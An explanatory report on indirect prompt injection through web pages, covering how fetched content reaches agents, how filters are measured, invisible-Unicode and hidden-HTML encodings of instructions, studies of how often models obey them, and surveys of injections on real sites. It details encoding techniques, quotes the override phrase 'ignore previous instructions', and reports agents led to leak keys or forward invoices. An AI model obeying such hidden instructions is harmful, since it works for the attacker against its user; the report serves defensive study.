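# Hidden instructions in web pages read by AI agents, and how well input filters stop them

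## What does an agent read when it fetches a page, and where can a filter sit?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a program that fetches a web page or sends a message. Anyone who controls a page that an agent fetches can add instructions meant for the agent, not for human readers. If the agent follows them, it does what that person wants instead of what its user asked for. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. A boundary filter is a program that checks a page after the agent's software fetches it and before the model receives it. What such a filter can achieve depends on how the page gets into the model.

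A language model takes in text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one, and produces its output one token at a time. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. The window has to hold the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which names the tool and its inputs in an agreed format. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces either an answer or another tool call. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes this process in browsing agents as a loop: the agent observes the state of a page, reasons about the next step, acts (by clicking a button, for instance) and receives the page's new state.

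### From the web server to the model

Suppose a user gives an agent the address of a news story and the request "summarise this page". The model calls the fetch tool with that address. The tool contacts the web server, which returns a response over HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers share. The response starts with headers, which are short labelled lines giving details such as its date and content type. After the headers comes the body, which is normally HTML and mixes the text of the story with tags for layout, links, scripts and comments. A browser uses the HTML to draw the page, but much of it never appears on the screen.

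The agent's software must turn the response into a page view, the form in which the page reaches the model. Some agents extract text and structure from the HTML, and others take a screenshot and analyse the image. The choice affects how well an injection works. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took 100 injected instructions from real pages and had 13 models summarise the pages in four views. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, which is the page with its HTML tags removed. The rate was 1.1% on the HTML itself, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it, and 0.2% on the raw response with its headers. Plain text did worst because the HTML shows when a page's styling hides an instruction from human readers, but without the tags the instruction looks like any other sentence on the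 page. The rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because some runs failed. These views are too long for some models' context windows, and 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the raw ones ended in an error.

This stage is the retrieval boundary. The fetching software holds the story in memory as a string of text, and the model has not received any of it, so whatever a filter removes here never reaches the model. The filter can run before text extraction, when the HTML still shows which elements a browser would hide, or afterwards, when it can check the exact text the model will get.

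Developers already run code at this point for other reasons. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation describes an option in which Claude, the company's model, writes a short program to pick out the relevant parts of a fetched page before they enter the context window. This is meant to save tokens, since an average 10 kB page takes about 2,500 tokens and a large 100 kB documentation page about 25,000. With this tool, the fetch and the model's reading of the page both happen within one request to Anthropic's servers, so a developer who wants to put a separate filter between them must also supply the fetching tool.

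The last step joins the page to the request. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, write it as

P = Combine(T, C, f(I))

where I is the user's instruction, f(I) is the application's version of that instruction, C is the external content, T is a template that says how to fit them together, and P is the prompt that the model receives. An attacker controls part of C. In their example the page is a report about a rugby player's torn chest muscle, with one extra sentence that asks for an advertisement for antivirus software. GPT-4 summarised the injury and then recommended the software.

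### Why page text can pass for the user's request

Current systems label the parts of P. OpenAI (2025) documents the format for its gpt-oss models, in which special tokens mark the start and end of every message and a header gives its role as system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The roles also form an order of authority, with system messages at the top and tool output at the bottom. In its example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the model calls a weather tool. The software adds the tool's output as a tool message and sends the whole sequence back through the model. A fetched page can enter the sequence as a tool message too, the role with the least authority.

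But nothing forces the model to respect the label. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by making the database engine treat whatever arrives in the field as data, never as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

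The lack of separation begins at the model's first layer. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers, and in an ordinary model the word "send" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the user or from a web page. The model has to infer the source from context. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tests an experimental design that rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed angle, so that the same word has a different embedding in data than in an instruction. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text attacks and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. This is a real improvement but far from the guarantee that a parameterised query gives. The design also requires changing the model and training it further, which a developer who rents a model over the internet cannot do.

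Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how role labels affect models internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each label and trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activity, to tell which label a token stood under. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. They then tested the probe on text that was written like a user's request but carried the tool label. For one model, the probe gave an 87.6% probability that this was user text and 9.3% that it was tool output, so the style had outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where the probe found the least to 70% where it found the most.

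Recent models can still resist some hidden instructions. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested followed it in no more than 2% of cases. They attribute this resistance to training on familiar attacks. But when the page also contained text that imitated the model's own reasoning, between 56% and 70% of attacks succeeded.

In early 2023, the term "prompt injection" was a few months old, and most work assumed that the attacker was the person typing. That February, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker needs no access to the agent or its user and only has to place text where the agent is likely to find it. One of their cases was Bing Chat, which Microsoft had built into a sidebar of its Edge browser. The chatbot could read the page the user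 had open, and instructions on that page influenced it even when the user could not see them. They also observed that some systems then did not apply their input filters to retrieved text.

### What a filter at the retrieval boundary can do

A filter on the user's message does little against this attack, because the user is the victim. In the news story example, it would check the harmless words "summarise this page". Microsoft's Prompt Shields service has filters for two kinds of attack, which its documentation treats separately. In user prompt attacks, users try to get round a system's rules, and the service checks the user's input for these attempts. In document attacks, third parties plant instructions in documents, emails or web pages. The service checks the user's input for these too, since a user may pass on a document without knowing what is in it, and it also checks tool responses,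 which makes that second check a boundary filter.

A boundary filter can strip, flag or block. Stripping removes the suspect passages and passes on the rest of the page. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of this type built from a second language model, which receives the user's task along with each tool result and returns the result without anything that looks like an injection. Flagging passes the page on unchanged with a warning, so it prevents harm only if a person or another program acts on the warning. Blocking withholds the whole page. Microsoft's service can flag or block, and Microsoft advises customers who get too many false alarms to switch from blocking to flagging, or to consider exempting trusted sources from the check.

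The user will notice if a filter wrongly blocks the news story, because there will be no summary, but if the filter wrongly strips two paragraphs from the story, the user may never notice the gap in the summary.

Filters range from a few lines of code that delete invisible Unicode characters to classifiers, models that score a text as containing an injection or not. A list of forbidden phrases is the simplest design, but it is weak. David C warns that an attacker can reword a blocked phrase in endless ways. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation fraudsters use on people, more than simple commands to override earlier instructions.

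### How to measure a filter

Suppose that a filter checks 100 pages, and that 10 of them contain an injection.

| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected pages | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless pages | 9 | 81 | 90 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the filter flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages that it flags, 9 out of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are real attacks, 8 out of 17, or 47%.

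Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages in a sample of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about 8 per million. If the filter in the table checked a million pages with that rate of injection, it would flag six or seven injected pages and about 100,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be below 0.01%. The true rate is probably higher, because they searched for known phrases and would have missed unfamiliar wording. An attacker targeting a particular agent will also choose pages that agent is likely to visit. Still, precision measured on a test in which half the pages contain attacks is almost no guide to precision in ordinary browsing.

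Two more measures describe the agent with the filter in place. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use both in *AgentDojo*, a test environment with 97 user tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking applications. Code determines whether a task or an attack succeeded by inspecting the agent's output and the state of the applications, for example whether money has left an account. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

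To extend the example, suppose the user sets one task per page and the filter blocks every page it flags. Suppose also that without the filter, the agent follows 4 of the 10 injections and completes 81 of the 90 tasks on harmless pages, for an attack success rate of 40% and a benign utility of 90%. With the filter, eight injections never reach the agent, and the agent follows one of the other two, so the attack success rate falls to 10%. But the filter also blocks nine harmless pages. If the agent would have completed all nine of those tasks, benign utility falls to 72 out of 90, or 80%. The filter caught eight injections but prevented only three successful attacks, because the agent would have ignored the other five.

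A filter should therefore be judged by how much harm it prevents relative to how much harmless content it damages. The tradeoff can be discouraging. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks on agents, tested the detector PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard cut the success rate of a fixed attack from under 10% to zero, but it also lowered benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. The benchmark's own attacks still succeeded against the filtered agent in 8.2% of cases, more often than the fixed attack had succeeded without a filter.

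## How do invisible characters carry instructions, and do models obey them?

Some characters in a web page take up no space on the screen, but a program that reads the page's text still receives them. Attackers use these characters to spell out hidden messages and to break up words so that filters don't recognise the words. Attackers also use related characters that make text appear in a different order from the one in which the page stores it.

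### Code points, bytes and glyphs

Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, called its code point. People write code points in hexadecimal (base 16, with the digits 0 to 9 and A to F) after the prefix "U+", so the capital letter R is U+0052. *Unicode* (Ullrich, 2025) describes several encoding schemes, which are rules for turning code points into bytes. Web pages mostly use UTF-8, which stores each ASCII character (the unaccented English letters, the digits and common punctuation) as one byte and every other character as two, three or four bytes. The letter R, for example, is the single byte 52 in hexadecimal.

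A person sees a character as a glyph, the shape that a font draws for it. Some characters have no glyph of their own because they exist to guide the layout of the text around them. *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode standard, describes many of these. The zero width space (U+200B) marks a place where a line may break in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put visible spaces between words. The zero width non-joiner (U+200C) keeps two neighbouring letters from joining, for example in Persian. A variation selector selects a particular form of the character before it.

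Whether a character is invisible also depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories by displaying each one in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Only 130 had no visible effect, and some of those may still show up in other browsers or editors. In 2024, several readers of *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, opened a linked file that should show a pair of square brackets with nothing between them. They saw accented letters and symbols between the brackets because their software had misidentified the file's encoding.

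### Spelling out a hidden message

The Language Log file contains the words "Language Log" in tag characters, which are invisible Unicode characters that mirror ASCII. Each tag character's code point is the ordinary character's code point plus E0000, so R (U+0052) becomes U+E0052.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) uses the harmless instruction "Reply VIOLET" to compare tag characters with another method, zero-width binary. Each ASCII character corresponds to eight binary digits, and Graves writes a zero width space for each 0 and a zero width non-joiner for each 1. R is 01010010, so it becomes eight invisible characters. "Reply VIOLET" has 12 characters, counting the space, so it becomes 96 zero-width characters or 12 tag characters.

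Variation selectors can also encode text. Unicode has 256 of them, 16 at U+FE00 to U+FE0F and 240 at U+E0100 to U+E01EF (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*), so each one can stand for one of the 256 possible values of a byte. Gao and colleagues used the selectors for a jailbreak, a different attack in which the person typing tries to get answers that the model would normally refuse to give. They added strings of selectors to harmful questions, which changed the tokens the model received but not what appeared on the screen. The author of a web page can plant the same characters.

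| Form of "Reply VIOLET" | What R becomes | Characters | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | U+0052 | 12 | 12 |
| Zero-width binary | Eight characters, each U+200B or U+200C | 96 | 288 |
| Tag characters | U+E0052 | 12 | 48 |
| Variation selectors, numbered in order from 0 | U+E0142 | 12 | 48 |

UTF-8 stores U+E0052, the tag version of R, as four bytes. In binary, with a leading zero to make 21 bits, the number E0052 is 011 100000 000001 010010. UTF-8 puts the marker 11110 before the first group of bits and the marker 10 before each of the others. This gives 11110011 10100000 10000001 10010010, or F3 A0 81 92 in hexadecimal. Every tag letter starts with the same three bytes, and the fourth is the ordinary letter's byte plus 40 in hexadecimal. For R, 52 becomes 92. A commenter on the Language Log post listed the bytes of the test file, and they follow this pattern. An ordinary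 L is 4C, and its tag version is F3 A0 81 8C.

Many language models can receive these rare characters because they use byte-level tokenizers. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. The vocabulary of a byte-level tokenizer has one token for each of the 256 possible bytes, plus longer tokens for sequences that often occur together, so it can represent any text. If a character is too rare to have its own token, the tokenizer uses the character's bytes instead, and the tag version of R can reach the model as up to four tokens. Measurements by Gao and colleagues fit this explanation. Of the 256 variation selectors, 240 (94%) take four bytes in UTF-8, and in several models' tokenizers, more than 90% of the selectors became exactly four tokens.

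The model must also have learned what these tokens spell. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, suspected that the training data had contained tag characters. The regular byte pattern of tag characters probably helps, because the last byte alone identifies the letter. Zero-width binary is harder to read, since the model has to convert each group of eight characters into a letter. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) proposes a harmless use of the same ability, hiding tag characters in assignment briefs to catch students who paste the brief into a chatbot and hand in the answer. It notes that several leading models read these characters as ordinary text.

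The Unicode Consortium's code chart now marks only one of the 97 tag characters, U+E0001, as deprecated, meaning that the standard advises against using it. According to the Consortium, the characters were originally meant for labelling the language of a text, and version 5.1 of the standard deprecated them. Version 8.0 reversed this for all but two, and version 9.0 restored one more and gave the characters a new use in emoji. The Consortium still discourages using them for language labels. Many descriptions of the attack, however, call tag characters deprecated. Graves dates the deprecation to Unicode 5.0, and Microsoft (2026) calls the block "now largely deprecated".

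The flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters. Microsoft's first detection rule for email treated every tag character as suspicious, so it kept raising false alarms on messages with those emojis.

### Breaking up words to get past a filter

An invisible character can defeat a filter without carrying any message. Suppose a filter searches for the word "funding". If the sender puts an invisible character between "fun" and "ding", the reader still sees "funding", but the stored text no longer contains that unbroken sequence of letters.

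In 2026, Microsoft found criminals putting invisible characters into phishing emails on a large scale. A detection rule its researchers had written to find hidden instructions for AI assistants matched about 21,000 emails on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. The emails offered business loans, and the ones Microsoft sampled contained no instructions for an AI. The senders had put the tag version of the space character (U+E0020) into words such as "funding". The volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February, and the high-volume phase ended in mid-May.

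A classifier can fail for a similar reason. According to Microsoft, a model that recognizes "funding" as a familiar token may instead receive "fun", an odd token and "ding". An attacker could split the key words of a prompt injection this way, and the agent's model might still correctly interpret a sentence that the filter missed.

Microsoft recommends removing invisible characters before any other check looks at the text, and treating tag characters as a warning sign, since they are rare in ordinary email outside the flag emojis. The trick gained the senders little in this campaign, because other checks, such as the reputation of the sender and the links, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. A filter that receives only the text of a fetched page has no such evidence.

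### Showing text in a different order

Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, and a single line may mix them with English. Bidirectional controls are Unicode characters that set the direction in which software displays a stretch of text. They don't change the order in which the text is stored.

*Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023) introduced an attack that uses these controls to disguise program code. In the paper's example, a right-to-left control makes a file that stores "a b c" appear on screen as "c b a". Extra controls can swap groups of letters while keeping the order within each group, so a file that stores "a b c d e f" appears as "d e f a b c".

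This also works with whole words. If each word keeps its left-to-right direction inside a right-to-left stretch, a page that stores "cats chase dogs" shows "dogs chase cats". A person who checks the page on a screen then reads the opposite of what a model receives in the stored text. In program code, an attacker can put the controls into comments and quoted text so that a reviewer sees a harmless program made of the same pieces as the harmful one read by the compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program. Boucher and Anderson built working examples in several languages, including C, C++, C# and JavaScript.

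This technique is more limited for prompt injection than a hidden alphabet because it can rearrange an instruction on the screen but cannot hide it. The attacker therefore needs an innocent-looking sentence that contains the same words or letters. The technique is most dangerous where people approve text by looking at it before an agent uses it. *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023) recommends that code editors and code-hosting websites mark bidirectional controls with visible symbols or warnings, and that programming languages forbid controls left unclosed at the end of a comment or quoted text.

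### How often models obey

Graves measured how often models follow hidden instructions, using 30 trivia questions. Each question has a correct answer and a different answer that a model would give if it followed the hidden text. Graves inserted that text after the first word of the question, encoded as either zero-width binary or tag characters.

The test also varied how much help the model got from its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The unhinted prompt gave no help. A second prompt named the invisible code points and said that they encoded an instruction, but did not explain how. A third gave the full decoding rules. The fourth condition kept those rules but used a more aggressive hidden instruction, which told the model to ignore all previous instructions. With two encodings, four conditions for each, and a control without hidden text, each question had nine versions,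 for a total of 270 cases.

Graves ran these cases on five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, usually three times each. This produced 8,308 outputs. An output counted as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. The table gives the average over all versions with hidden text.

| Model | Compliance without the tool | Compliance with the tool |
|---|---|---|
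| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool makes such a difference because a program can decode the characters. For tag characters, it only has to subtract E0000 from each code point. Most of the compliant outputs that used the tool contained such code. Many agents can run code, so they can decode the characters the same way.

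But the tool had little effect unless the model also got hints. Without hints, no model complied in more than 1.1% of cases with the tool off, and compliance ranged from 0% to 11% with it on. With both the tool and hints, Claude Opus 4 followed tag-character instructions in 100% of cases.

Most of the high figures therefore measure whether a model can decode invisible text when told to. An attacker who controls only a web page cannot write the agent's system prompt, and Graves accepts that the hinted results do not describe such an attacker. The test also favored the attacker by placing the hidden text in the user's own question, which has more authority than a fetched page. The low rates without hints are similar to those Ye and colleagues found for plain commands hidden in web pages.

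The unhinted figures could still understate the danger from a careful attacker. Graves assumes that whoever writes a page cannot supply decoding hints, but they can add a visible sentence telling the model to decode what comes next. Rehberger did something similar in two 2025 attacks on coding agents. In Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, a short visible command before the hidden text made the attack more reliable. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, Rehberger used a visible phrase to tell the agent to decode and follow the hidden text. Graves did not test such hints, so the rate for a page with one could be well above 11% or close to zero.

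The models also differed in which characters they responded to. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed zero-width instructions in 69% to 70% of cases but almost never followed those written in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed instructions in tag characters more often (100%) than those in zero-width binary (48% to 68%). Graves suggests that the companies' tokenizers treat the characters differently. A simpler explanation for GPT-5.2 is that it may never have received the tag characters, since Rehberger wrote in 2025 that OpenAI removes them before they reach the model. If so, stripping stopped almost every attack that used tag characters, but an attacker could get round it by switching to zero-width characters.

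Graves's comparison of plain and aggressive wording is less reliable. Compliance was lower with the aggressive wording in Claude Opus 4 (23.9%, against 32.0% with the plain wording) and GPT-5.2 (6.1% against 11.8%), but higher in Claude Sonnet 4 (59.6% against 43.7%). However, the aggressive wording always came with full decoding rules, while the plain-wording averages appear to include the unhinted cases, in which models rarely complied. Sonnet's higher rate may therefore come from the hints. For the other two models, the aggressive wording probably reduced compliance by more than these figures show.

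The automatic grading adds some noise. On control questions, which had no hidden text, it marked between 62% and 90% of answers as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 82% to 62% when it had the tool, which Graves attributes to long answers that the grading program failed to match.

An earlier test found much higher rates without hints. In January 2025, Trend Micro, a security company that sells a filter for such attacks, tested seven models with tag-character instructions from Garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed in 87.5% of attempts, a later version of the same model in 56.25%, and Claude 3 Opus in 12.5%. Mixtral 8x7B had the lowest rate, 3.12%. These percentages are all multiples of 1/32, so each may come from as few as 32 attempts.

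Better training may partly explain the gap between 87.5% in this test and about 1% in Graves's, but the tests also used different models, instructions and scoring. In 2025, Rehberger had the impression that many models were getting better at interpreting tag characters. That is compatible with Graves's results, because a model can get better at decoding hidden text while becoming less likely to act on it.

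### What vendors have changed since 2024

Riley Goodside, a security researcher, showed the attack on ChatGPT on 11 January 2024, according to Robust Intelligence (2024). The pasted text contained an instruction spelled out in tag characters, and ChatGPT responded by calling an image generator. Within days, Rehberger published a tool for encoding and decoding such text.

That August, Rehberger described an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and documents. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot could have been hacked by some very low-tech methods*, the attack worked only if Copilot read an email or attachment from the attacker, Copilot had access to other programs, such as Slack, and the attacker used invisible characters. The attack could send private data to the attacker, which is called exfiltration. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by late August.

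Rehberger also reported the general problem to all the major model developers. By mid-2025, more than a year after most of these reports, only OpenAI appeared to have fixed it in the model or its API. Claude, Gemini and Grok still interpreted tag characters as instructions, so developers who built on them had to protect their own products.

Sourcegraph's fix for its coding agent, Amp, shows how simple that protection can be. Embrace The Red describes an attack in which hidden instructions made Amp search for a secret key and put it into a web address. Rehberger reported this on 14 June 2025, and Sourcegraph quickly fixed it, as far as Rehberger could tell by cleaning the input before the model received it. On 5 July he reported the similar flaw in Amazon Q Developer and gave Amazon the same main recommendation, to strip or neutralise tag characters before processing any input.

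In May 2025 the code-hosting site GitHub began to show a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text (GitHub, 2025). The warning helps people who review files on the website, but it doesn't remove the characters, so an agent that reads a file directly still receives them. In September the security company FireTail reported to Google that Gemini was vulnerable to tag characters. Google declined to fix this because it regarded the attack as social engineering, according to BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII Smuggling prompt injection vulnerability*. FireTail's chief executive advised organisations to stop Gemini from reading employees' email and calendars automatically until Google fixed the problem.

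For most of this period, the known attacks on AI systems were demonstrations by researchers. Before the phishing wave of February 2026, most of the matches left after Microsoft excluded flag emojis were tests by security researchers or harmless by-products of email systems. Then in October, Sublime Security, an email security company, published an account of an invoice fraud campaign that hid instructions for AI agents in its emails.

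*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails, sent mainly to financial controllers, that asked for payment of an invoice of about $88,000. Each email also had an invisible page element containing an instruction, written in tag characters, for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its attachment to an address at the target company. The address resembled one for accounts payable, so the attacker apparently hoped the invoice would enter the company's normal payment process.

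Sublime's test of the message on several models is more recent than Graves's, but Trent gives no model names or success rates. Some models never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and others identified it as an injection and advised the user to report the email. None of these responses was what the attacker wanted, but the models that repeated the hidden text had clearly read it.

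## Where do real web pages hide instructions, and how common are they?

An attacker can hide an instruction without using unusual characters. Browsers never display many parts of a web page, and a page's author can also make ordinary text invisible. Researchers who searched large collections of real pages found thousands of hidden instructions. Most were crude and asked for trivial things, and in the largest search, website owners had put most of them on their own sites.

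### The parts of a page that people do not see

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes a test with a fake council page about bin collections. The visible text gave the price of a yearly subscription as £52. Saxton had also planted six instructions for AI assistants, including one to say that the subscription was free. The instructions were in an HTML comment, white text on a white background, an image's alternative text, a one-pixel element, a block hidden by the page's styling, and a visible note addressed to AI assistants.

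Four of the six reached the model because the text extractor ignored the styling. It dropped only the comment and the alternative text, because HTML does not store them as ordinary text.

HTTP headers are another hiding place. A website can invent its own header names, and some now send headers such as X-AI or X-LLM with a message for AI systems. Browsers ignore these, and a model receives them only if the agent's software passes on the raw response. Pages also contain metadata, such as the title and summary that a messaging app shows when someone shares a link. Structured data, usually in a format called JSON-LD, gives search engines more detailed facts, such as a product's price.

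CSS, the language that controls a page's appearance, can hide text in the body of the page by shrinking it to nothing, making it transparent, moving it thousands of pixels off the screen or covering it with something else. A page can also add the instruction after loading. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that stored an instruction in encoded form. After a delay, a script decoded the instruction and added it to the page out of view. A filter that checks only the HTML from the server would receive the encoded string, but an agent working in a browser could receive the decoded instruction.

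In malicious font injection, a page stores one text and shows another. A font file contains a table that matches each code point to a glyph. Web pages can supply their own font files, and the glyph for "c" doesn't have to look like a "c". If a font draws "c" as "d", "a" as "o" and "t" as "g", a page that stores "cat" shows "dog". A person sees "dog", and so does an agent that works from screenshots, but an agent that reads the HTML or the extracted text receives "cat".

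A single font displays every stored "a" as the same shape, so it is hard to find a sensible sentence that displays as a different sensible sentence. An attacker can get around this by switching between several fonts. Stripping invisible characters does not stop the trick, because the stored text consists of ordinary characters. In this form, the trick deceives people who check a page by eye, but a filter that reads the stored text still receives the instruction in plain words. An attacker who targets agents that use screenshots can do the reverse and make harmless stored text look like an instruction, which leaves a text filter with nothing to find.

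### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues produced the estimate of about 8 injected pages per million. They processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They collected phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from earlier research and published attacks, then varied the verbs and nouns to reach 3,963 phrases. They searched for all the phrases in a single pass and found 27,860 matches.

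Many of the matches were tutorials, news articles or code examples that only discussed prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped similar matches and inspected them to decide whether the text worked as an instruction to an AI system or just described one. They accepted matches in headers without inspection, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. They confirmed 43% of the matches as injections, a total of 12,075 on 9,676 pages.

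These pages belong to only 285 hosts, about one in 87,000, because a site that adds an instruction often adds it to many pages. One wording, which asks for a story about a given subject, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. The page count is therefore a poor measure of how many people plant injections.

To collect more examples, the researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They retrieved only pages that matched their phrases, so these results can't be used to estimate how common injections are. Across all sources, they found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

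| Where the injection was | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51.3% |
| HTML elements in the page | 4,608 | 29.9% |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13.0% |
| Comments | 675 | 4.4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1.4% |

About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that never appear on the screen, because a browser draws only the HTML elements. When the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026 to check the injections in HTML elements, about a third of these were gone. Of the 2,939 they could still check, 92% were hidden. The most common method was low contrast between the text and its background, followed by covering the text with another element. But the researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for normal text, so some of it was probably faint rather than invisible.

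*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) describes a second scan of headers, in which the security company Signals Corps examined 217 million responses from Common Crawl. It found 7,959 sites that send headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. This seems to conflict with the 5,408 header injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in their Common Crawl sample alone.

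The conflict mostly disappears when we count sites. The 5,408 header injections came from at most 179 hosts, or 0.15 hosts per million addresses. If each of the 30 attempts in the Signals Corps scan came from a different site, that scan found 0.14 sites per million responses. The company also read the llms.txt files, which websites can use to give AI systems a guide to their contents, of 113,457 sites and found injection attempts in two.

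### Who writes the instructions, and why

Khodayari and colleagues traced 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample to the sites' own operators, who are not attackers in the usual sense. Another 17.6% came from people who publish on someone else's platform, such as employers who post job adverts. Only 1.8% were in comments or posts by ordinary users.

Most of the injections reuse the same wording. The researchers sorted the 15,387 injections into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of them. The most common template, a command to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another, a command to return a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appeared 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. The X-LLM header appeared on almost the same number of hosts, 1,017, so this is probably one message that many servers share.

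The researchers found these injections by searching for a list of phrases, which would miss an instruction in an image or in a language other than English. It is therefore partly circular to conclude from the repetition that a short list of phrases would stop most injections.

Many of the messages are defensive. The researchers labelled 4,093 as attempts to protect personal information or copyrighted work, for example by forbidding its use in training AI models. Another 3,096 are meant to expose bots. For example, an employer can recognise automated applications by instructing any AI that reads the job advert to begin the application with a certain phrase.

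The largest category contains 8,894 injections meant to disrupt the AI, almost always by making it produce nonsense. The labels can overlap, and sabotage can be hard to tell apart from defence. For example, one message asks for random numbers and then says that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property.

Only 13 of the 15,387 injections are attempts to get private data. Nine are requests for the system prompt and four are for secrets such as access keys. At least one of the 13 seems to be a joke, because it also includes a request for a limerick about cheese. Another 1,521 injections promote a product, a person or a page, but more than a third of those come from one site, whose text tells AI systems to treat it as the authoritative source on its subject.

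The injections also tend to stay in place. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of 8,620 of the pages, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection.

### How often models followed them

In the trial described earlier, Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of these injections on 13 models, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instructions in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML and 0.2% on raw responses.

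Runs that failed because the input was too long explain little of this difference. Excluding them raises the rates only to about 1.4% on HTML and 0.3% on raw responses. The structured browser snapshot supports the same conclusion, since its compliance rate was also 1.1% even though only 3.5% of its runs failed. Excluding failed runs is an imperfect correction, because the small models had the most trouble with long inputs and were also the most likely to follow the hidden instructions.

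The figure for plain text may be too low, because text extraction removes headers and comments, so the models never received injections placed there. If a third of the 100 injections were in such places, the models obeyed nearly 6% of those they received.

Models with up to 8 billion parameters followed the injection in 8.0% of the plain-text runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The closed-source models, which included GPT-5.4, pointed out the injection in 25.1% of all their runs, compared with 4.8% for the small models. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it, for instance by switching to German.

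These results measure whether models obey injected instructions, not whether obeying them causes harm. The models had no tools, and a summary full of random numbers is useless but not dangerous. The injections were also weak attacks, because 99% of those in the full collection try to replace the model's task outright, which makes them easy to reject for a model that keeps to the user's request.

### What a browser agent came across

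An archive such as Common Crawl cannot copy a user's inbox or private documents, but an agent may read both. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore started from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier had flagged about 603,000 of these pages, and a search for 25 text patterns brought the total to 1.15 million candidates.

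The researchers removed duplicates and had three language models judge each remaining page twice. They kept the 5.3% of these pages that received at least four of six votes for containing an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. They then replaced names and other private details but left the injections unchanged.

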